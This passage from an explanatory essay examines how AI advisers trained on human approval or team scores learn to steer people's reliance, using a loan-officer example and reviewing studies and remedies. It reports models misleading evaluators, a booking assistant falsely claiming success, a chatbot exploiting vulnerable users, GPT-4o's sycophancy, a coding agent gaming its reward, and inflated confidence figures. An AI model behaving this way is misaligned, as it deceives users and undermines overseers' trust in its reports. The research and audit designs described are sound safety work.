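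The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
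| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all the tests an evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

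For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted increased much less than before. On the reading task, many explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure. This is the most direct evidence that the source of the reward matters, although it comes from only 160 questions per task.

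In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the reading results. They found that the training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score mainly by sounding convincing.

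Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference version with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase while accuracy fell. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model and reasoning instructions, accuracy stayed near chance and the effect did not return, so the model or the instructions must also have made a difference.

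The researchers who re-examined the study didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the re-examination, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time can't check long articles either. On either interpretation, the reading experiment is better evidence about judges who can't check an answer than about RLHF in general. A loan officer with no time to open the file is in a similar position to those judges.

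### Finding the users who can be swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user satisfaction. They used a second language model to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B to produce more of the responses that these simulated users liked.

One test system was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to respond badly to being told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. A therapy-style chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

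Most real users wouldn't reward such responses, so the researchers reran the therapy experiment with only a few users who would. Even when these vulnerable people made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else appropriately. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers replaced those clues with others.

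A model that must treat all users alike trades gains from vulnerable users against losses with the rest, as with the five points the bank added to every officer's screen. If the model can tell users apart, it avoids this trade-off, so exploiting even a tiny vulnerable group can raise its score, and the average thumbs-up rate would hardly reveal it.

The researchers tried two main remedies, and neither worked reliably. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but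 in the booking experiment the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward harmful responses. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they trained are from 2024 and far weaker than current ones. The experiments are evidence that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but they don't estimate how many there are.

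### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on real users' ratings also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

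The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the bank's mixed score, in which giving satisfaction more weight reduces the penalty for bad advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

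OpenAI's tests before the release had much the same weakness as the training. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of users' positive response. Testing whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to please them.

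The episode shows that this kind of failure can reach real users despite a company's usual checks, which the simulations couldn't establish. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's memory and training data, and published no measurements that would separate the effects. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

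### How much carries over to verified outcomes

A team score that checks the true outcome of every decision penalizes a system for persuading people of something false. The comparison in which Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers supports this only indirectly, because their reward did not depend on how people responded, including whether they relied on the system.

Verification also has to be thorough. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' main experiment was objective because it came from automatic tests. But it used only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Checking only part of an outcome can therefore have much the same effect as asking a hurried person whether the answer looks right.

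An AI can also raise its score by steering its failures into cases the score leaves out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that Cursor retrains as often as every five hours on signals from its users. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the developers had to change the reward again.

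Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. That argument is fair for broken commands but less convincing for a question that sounds conscientious. The developers caught that problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code.

Lending has a similar gap. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If the model wrongly recommends refusing someone and the officer agrees, nobody sees the mistake. The bank could leave refusals out of the score, but then the model could avoid being tested on doubtful borrowers by recommending refusal. Or the bank could ask the officer whether each refusal was right, but that would bring the officer's reaction back into the score.

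## Whether steering lasts once people learn from experience

Vodrahalli and colleagues used responses they had already collected to set the AI's overstated confidence, which improved decisions when they tested it. But people who keep using a system learn how often its advice is right, and they may then interpret its stated confidence differently.

### How inflation can feed on itself

A model trained on people's responses learns to show higher confidence figures because people then accept its advice more often. People then notice that advice shown at 90% is right less than 90% of the time, and they start to require a higher figure before accepting it. When the developers retrain the model on these new responses, it raises its figures again.

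The strict officer insists on 90% when 75% would be enough given the bank's payoffs. Suppose the labels' true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the officer sees how every case turns out. In the first retraining, the model learns to add 15 points to every figure, capped at 100%.

| Stage | Shown for labels that are right 75%, 85% and 95% of the time | Officer accepts | Team's return |
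|---|---|---|---|
| Honest figures | 75%, 85%, 95% | 90% and above | 0.58 |
| First retraining | 90%, 100%, 100% | 90% and above | 0.625 |
| Officer learns | 90%, 100%, 100% | 100% only | 0.605 |
| Second retraining | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% only | 0.625 |
| Officer learns | 100%, 100%, 100% | Nothing | 0.50 |

After the first retraining, the officer learns that labels shown at 90% are right only 75% of the time. Labels shown at 100% still meet the officer's standard, because they are right 92.5% of the time on average. After the second retraining, the AI therefore shows 100% for every label worth accepting under the bank's payoffs. Those labels are right 87.5% of the time, and once the officer learns this, even a label shown at 100% no longer meets the standard. The officer then solves every case alone, and the team earns less than it did with honest figures.

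The collapse comes sooner because the display cannot go above 100%. A display that multiplies the odds, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' can, never quite reaches 100%, but this only delays the problem. To keep up with this officer, it would have to triple the odds again each round. A label that is right 75% of the time would appear as 90% in the first round, 96% in the second, 99% in the third and, after rounding, 100% in the fourth.

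### When the cycle stops

Whether the process settles depends on why the officer demanded 90%. The suspicious officer needs only 75%, but subtracts 15 points from every figure. The first retraining inflates the figures enough to make that subtraction correct. The officer then accepts exactly the labels worth accepting, and further inflation would lower the score. Accurate figures would have led to the same decisions, because the officer would have learned from the outcomes to stop subtracting.

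Experience doesn't change the strict officer's standard, so inflating the figures always raises the system's score in the short run. A system scored over the long run would stop inflating them before they became useless as a signal. Its best display shows a single figure for every label that is at least 80% likely to be right. Of those labels, 90% are right, so the officer keeps accepting them even after learning exactly how the display works. The team then earns 0.62. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example persuades the judge in the same way.

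Learning corrects the officer's belief about what the figure means, but it doesn't end the steering, because the officer still can't tell an 80% label from a 99% one. The accountable officer, who loses four units for a mistake, would no longer benefit from the advice, because by that officer's own payoffs, accepting these labels is worth exactly as much as solving the cases.

### How quickly people correct a distorted figure

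Li and Steyvers tested whether people can learn to correct a constant distortion. Participants watched moving dots of two colours, and an AI said which colour had more dots and how confident it was. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue to whether it was "right". The AI was right half the time in every condition.

| Condition | When to believe the AI | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
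|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People in the overconfident condition believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. By then they were as accurate as people who had seen standard confidence.

The reversed condition, in which the AI was more often right when it was less confident, was much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. Li and Steyvers's learning model suggests that these participants came to ignore the AI's confidence figure instead of treating lower confidence as a sign that the AI was more likely to be right.

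The experiment made learning unusually easy. People got feedback after every answer, and the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who read them perfectly would have scored 97%. A small distortion on a less informative display takes much longer to notice, so experience protects people less well against mild exaggeration than against gross exaggeration. If a bank adds 15 points, an officer who keeps count needs about 16 labels shown at 90% before the expected shortfall is twice the size of ordinary chance variation. If it adds five points, the officer needs about 144.

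### What confident mistakes do to later trust

People can also overcorrect and keep distrusting figures that have become reliable. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions' premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

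One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. These people bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. After the errors, they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five right answers with very low confidence lowered people's bets less, but still reduced earnings to 4.2 cents.

People's judgment recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. In a version with nine confident errors, participants judged 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after it. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, still below the 6.8 cents bet by people who had seen no confident errors. Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets on the other topic fell by about half as much as bets on the affected one.

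Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with Vodrahalli and colleagues' results, because the earlier experiment didn't study effects over time. Dhuliawala and colleagues' test was also much harsher than a slightly inflated display. If labels shown at 90% are really right 85% of the time, five in a row will be wrong only about once in 13,000 runs. The game also took only about seven minutes, so we can't tell from it whether the distrust would last for weeks.

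### When people rarely see the outcome

In these experiments, people learned the right answer within seconds. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compared people who got such feedback with people who didn't. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received advice from a fictional human adviser, and could then revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and each adviser was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five.

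When people learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, the adviser's accuracy determined how far they moved towards the advice, and they rated confident but wrong advisers the least credible. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference. People moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% towards an unsure adviser's.

A survey of trust would have missed much of this influence. People without feedback rated confident, accurate advisers 3.5 for credibility, while people who had seen that the advisers were accurate rated them 4.4. Yet both groups moved about equally far towards the advice.

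Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that feedback had the same effect in conversations with language models. People answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. The researchers told some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one. With feedback, people came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one 38%.

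Jones and colleagues chose questions that people usually found hard, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice themselves. Participants also had only five conversations to learn from. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations without explicit feedback, likewise found no overall learning over time.

Steering can therefore last longest where outcomes are slow or hidden. A bank may retrain its model many times before a loan defaults, so by the time a loan officer learns to discount the old figures, the display that showed them may no longer be in use.

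### How the cost of checking shapes trust

People might not bother to check advice even when they can. Sah and colleagues let one group give up a lottery ticket to get feedback on each photograph. Out of five chances, people with a confident adviser did this 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for people with an unsure one. Confidence also made people more willing to follow the advice.

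*Trust or Check?*, by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), models the longer-run effects of this cost. It treats trust as checking less often. Users either always adopt an AI system, never adopt it, or check how its developer has behaved and respond accordingly. Of those who check, some do so every round, while others check less often after three good or three bad rounds. Developers choose between a safe product and a cheaper, unsafe one. Over time, both users and developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

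In the main simulations, a safe system gives its user 4 units per round. A user who checks it every round loses part of that to checking, one who checks less often after three good rounds loses a little under half as much, and one who never checks keeps all 4 units. As more developers behave safely, users benefit more from not checking, and an unsafe developer can then gain more.

When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, enough users kept doing it that developers stayed safe. When each check reduced the payoff by 0.5 units, the population cycled as users checked less, developers cut corners, and users checked more again. At 1 unit, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users eventually abandoned the technology. The penalty for unsafe products in these runs was too small to deter developers by itself. When users and developers instead learned by trial and error,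 a minority of users who checked occasionally were enough to keep developers safe, even at 1 unit per check.

The study has no human participants, and its developers choose how safe a product is, not how confident its advice sounds. The comparison with an adviser is still useful. After a long run of good advice, opening the file seems wasteful to an officer, and once the officer stops doing it, any later inflation of the adviser's confidence is harder to notice.

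### When the best advice today is not the best teaching

An adviser that accounts for how people learn can also help them get better at the task. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor will use to predict a patient's risk. Accuracy is the goal for both, but the doctor gives some tests the wrong weight.

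In their example, the correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to the doctor's expected error, while including it adds the square of the doctor's mistake about the weight. Leaving out the first test adds 0.09 and including it adds 0.25, so the algorithm does better today by withholding the most informative test. Showing only the other two gives an error of 0.0925, while showing all three gives 0.2525.

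Suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. If it keeps withholding the first test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Withholding gives a lower total error over two patients, but showing all three tests is better by the third, with a total of 0.2525 against 0.2725. If patients keep coming, showing all three is better whenever the algorithm gives each patient more than 64% as much weight as the one before.

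Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. A more patient algorithm, or a doctor who learns faster, leads to a more informative choice of tests. The algorithm's score depends only on the accuracy of the doctor's own predictions. In Oberman's example, the reward rose with reliance, so a longer session made it worthwhile to build dependence. A longer horizon can therefore favour either dependence or teaching, depending on the score.

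The researchers also ask whether withholding a test simplifies the doctor's problem or manipulates the doctor, and say there is no formal distinction between the two. They find withholding a test more troubling when it leads to invasive or costly tests that reveal less than the alternatives.

Their model assumes that using a test always brings the doctor's beliefs closer to the truth, which requires some form of feedback. If the doctor never found out how patients fared, the doctor might keep misreading the first test, and the algorithm would then score best by withholding that test from every patient.

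## Training and design choices that weaken the incentive

A developer who doesn't want to reward an adviser for making its users dependent can stop the score from counting changes in the user.

### Leaving changes in the user out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a general method for weakening such incentives. They call part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their method rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the developer fills in the state the delicate part would have had under some default behaviour and lets everything else respond normally.

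In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An agent with ordinary training pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new objective scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the new objective removes only the incentive to push.

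For an AI adviser, a developer could hold fixed the model of how the human responds to advice. The adviser would still get credit when an honest "70%" leads the officer to open the file, but not for making the officer more trusting next month. Oberman's adviser would then lose approval by building dependence and gain nothing in return, and the robot that dropped bottles on purpose would only lose the points for them.

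Freezing the response model doesn't stop the adviser from misstating its confidence in each message. A frozen model of the wary officer, who accepts only labels shown at 90% or more, still rewards a false 90% over an honest 85%. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept their user model fixed in this way, and the best display still inflated the AI's confidence. A frozen model can also hide the harm from this inflation, because it leaves out how real officers learn to discount inflated figures.

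It also removes the reward for changing people in good ways. The robot that built trust by clearing the bottles first would get no extra reward for that order. Noti and colleagues' algorithm would withhold the most informative test from every patient, because a doctor whose behavior is held fixed never learns to read it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the system win users' loyalty through good recommendations. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues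 say is hard to prove.

Training on a short horizon is a cruder version of the same idea. The developer scores each message only on the next decision, so the adviser gains nothing from later reliance. But this ignores every later effect, including loyalty earned through good advice, and it still rewards the adviser for misstating its confidence in the current message.

The training method can also reintroduce a long horizon, as it did when Krueger and colleagues copied their most successful agents. A bank that scores each decision separately, then keeps whichever model did best over a year, could create the same problem. Krueger and colleagues suggested moving learners between groups of users so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, the drift slowed at first but eventually increased, because moving the learners also made the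 recommendations more accurate.

### Taking the confidence figure out of the team score

A developer can split an adviser into two parts to stop it from misstating its confidence. One part predicts whether the borrower will repay. The developer trains it for accuracy alone, checks its calibration, and sends its figure straight to the screen. The other part learns from the team score, but it can change only the wording, the explanation and the layout.

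The screen must show the predictor's own figure. Requiring only calibration would still allow it to show 90% for every label, which worked best with the strict officer in the long run. That figure is calibrated, but it doesn't show which labels are doubtful.

Honest figures lower the team's score when the user is too cautious. With the strict officer, the team would score about 0.04 less per case with honest figures than with the single 90% figure. The rule would also give up the accuracy gained from Vodrahalli and colleagues' inflated display, at least until people learned to discount the inflation.

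Beginners shown accurate confidence figures might also miss a chance to improve their own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, overcautious figures reduced people's calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.04, where zero is perfect. But people's accuracy at recognizing cancerous cells rose by about three to four points in every group, including the one shown accurate figures.

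This split doesn't control the words around the number. Li and Yin changed people's decisions by altering only the explanation, and calling a case "obvious" could also change decisions, even next to an honestly reported 70%.

### Calibrating to what the person already knows

Even an honest, calibrated confidence score is sometimes not enough for a sensible user to decide well. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study people who form an opinion before seeing the AI's confidence. They assume that more confidence, whether the person's or the AI's, never makes the person less willing to act. They prove that in some situations, nobody who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

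Suppose an officer interviews each borrower, forms a view, sees the AI's probability of repayment, and then lends or refuses. This is what would happen if the bank lent to 200 borrowers:

| AI's figure | Officer is doubtful | Officer is confident |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 of 80 repay (55%) | 16 of 20 repay (80%) |
| 80% | 8 of 20 repay (40%) | 72 of 80 repay (90%) |

The AI is calibrated, since 60 of the hundred borrowers shown at 60% repay, and 80 of the hundred shown at 80%. The officer's judgment is informative too, since 52% of the borrowers the officer doubts repay, compared with 88% of the others. But among borrowers the officer doubts, those shown at 60% repay more often than those shown at 80%. The officer's doubts about borrowers at 60% may mostly reflect a weak credit record that the AI has already counted. When the officer doubts a borrower at 80%, it's more likely because of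 something the AI can't see, such as an evasive answer about a job.

The best policy is to refuse only the doubtful borrowers shown at 80%, which gives 144 right decisions. An officer following it would lend to doubtful borrowers shown at 60% but refuse those shown at 80%, which looks absurd. A sensible officer can do no better than lend to everyone, which gives 140 right decisions.

The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the officer's own confidence, a technique called multicalibration. The officer first records a view, and the screen then shows 55%, 80%, 40% or 90%, as in the table. Lending whenever the figure is above 50% gives all 144 right decisions, and every figure is true. The AI's message depends on the user only because the user's opinion is evidence about the loan.

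The officer has to know that the figure already includes their own doubts. An officer who lowered it again and refused the borrowers shown at 55% would make only 136 right decisions, fewer than with the original display. The method also does not address tone or explanations.

The evidence from people is modest so far. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed answers from 471 people to four kinds of question in a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on city photographs, where the AI's confidence was most closely aligned with their own. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the researchers urge caution.

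Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence matched the players' by biasing which cards the players saw. When the match was good, players who had first picked the less likely colour ended up with the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often.

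That comparison mixes the effect of the AI's figures with the effect of seeing different cards. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI using data from 302 other players. Recalibration raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for an increase was weak among players who had started with the wrong colour.

A better fit between human and AI confidence may also help people learn when to follow the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures regret, the total payoff a learner loses compared with one who already knows the best policy. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, regret in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). If the two kinds of confidence fit perfectly,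 a simple learning method keeps regret to about √(H × T × log T).

B disappears because the learner needs only one cutoff for each level of their own confidence. With four human levels and ten AI levels, the learner has to find four cutoffs instead of 40 separate answers. On data from the card game and Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, methods that used this pattern had less regret than one that didn't, except when predicting people's incomes. However, the learners were algorithms, and they saw the outcome of every decision. The researchers leave harder cases to future work, such as lending, where a refusal hides the outcome.

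### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If the score comes from users' ratings, the AI is still rewarded for pleasing them even when the screen shows an accurate figure. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects ratings after the consequences are known, and simulates those consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow. A simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and decides whether to buy something. A language model then checks whether the product meets the shopper's needs, and the shopper rates the chatbot with that knowledge. The simulated outcome depends on the product and not on the chatbot's description of it, so falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution no longer improves the rating.

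The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight, then tested both on 200 people. True utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
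|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about as satisfied with both chatbots at first, so a company that asked for ratings at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between them. But people did much better with the hindsight version. The method had no visible drawback in this test, though using it requires waiting for outcomes or simulating them.

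A simulation can also be wrong. The chatbot can't gain by distorting it, but training would still reward advice that suits the simulation's mistakes.

Rating an AI in hindsight catches only the errors that the outcome reveals. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Hindsight ratings also wouldn't penalize a deception that turned out well, such as showing the strict officer 90% confidence in a label that is right 85% of the time.

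### Paying people to decide for themselves

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) change what people earn and leave the AI unchanged. In Bansal and colleagues' model, a bonus for solving a case correctly cancels the effect of effort on the acceptance threshold if it equals λ/a, the penalty for effort divided by the person's chance of being right. For the loan officer, that bonus is 0.5, and it raises the threshold from 75% to 100%.

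Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the officer's effort is counted. If cases are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the bonus lowers team utility from 0.625 to 0.5, excluding the payment itself, because the officer does work that wasn't worth the effort. Holstein and colleagues call the original behaviour overreliance because they judge it by accuracy, but it was appropriate when judged by team utility.

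In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the image independently. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for independently solving an image on which the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
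| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

People could game the bonus on every image by looking at the AI's answer, choosing to solve the image themselves, and entering the same answer. Some told the researchers that they did this. Part of the fall in measured reliance therefore came from people who still used the AI's answer but entered it as their own.

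The targeted bonus worked better. On images that people usually identify better than the AI, it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. But it also increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 with no bonus, so the slowdown offset the gain in accuracy.

Neither bonus changes what the AI gains by influencing people. If a bonus makes people less willing to accept advice, the AI's reward for giving better advice shrinks, but its reward for persuading someone to accept may not. Further training on these people's decisions could therefore make persuasion more rewarding relative to accuracy. ToP-ToM showed that rewarding a robot for gaining trust can also backfire, because the reward favoured deceptions that the teammate wouldn't discover.

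### Developers' written rules

Some developers also state which kinds of influence they want their models to avoid. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under its guidelines, Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive reliance, but reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve.

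This standard covers interests that a team score can miss, such as an officer's wish to stay skilled. The constitution is stricter about honesty. It says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone, and rules out even white lies. Adding five points to a wary officer's figure would break that rule even if it led the officer to make better decisions. One reason the constitution gives is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in later ones.

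OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists rules against lying, sycophancy and the targeted manipulation of political views. The rule against lying applies more directly to the bank's extra five points than the warning about agendas, which may not cover them because the bank and the officer both want good decisions.

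A written rule doesn't change the score, so training can still reward a model for breaking it. OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec in February 2025 and released its sycophantic GPT-4o update two months later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The day that article was published, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

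### An audit that varies the user's trust

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, a system can intentionally steer a user's reliance only if its score depends on that reliance, as a team score does. That dependence doesn't show that the system is steering anyone, so an auditor still has to check whether its messages change with the user's trust. One way to do this is to keep the facts of a case the same and change only how much the user trusts the AI.

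For a loan adviser, the auditor could prepare 100 files and submit each one twice. In one version, the user has accepted the last ten recommendations. In the other, the user has overruled them. The auditor would then compare the two messages for each file:

- The label and the stated probability should stay the same.
- Warnings about serious weaknesses in the evidence should appear in both.
- The length and style of the explanation may differ, but the reasons for and against the label should not become one-sided.

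If the adviser gives a figure of 85% to a trusting user and 90% to a wary one for the same file, it is adjusting the figure to the user. Suppose each figure varies randomly by about 10 points from run to run. With 100 pairs, the average difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a five-point shift would be easy to detect.

The two versions must not differ in anything that bears on the loan. If the wary user says the borrower lied about a job, the AI should report lower confidence, and human-aligned calibration depends on such adjustments. A record of the AI's past mistakes could also justify lower confidence. The auditor should therefore give the AI the same track record with both users and vary only how the users responded to it.

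An adviser that adds five points to its confidence for every user would pass this test, so the auditor also needs to compare stated confidence with actual outcomes. To test the effect of team scoring, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on accuracy and one on the team's results, and audit both. If only the second copy changes its figures depending on how much the user trusts it, the team score is the likely cause.
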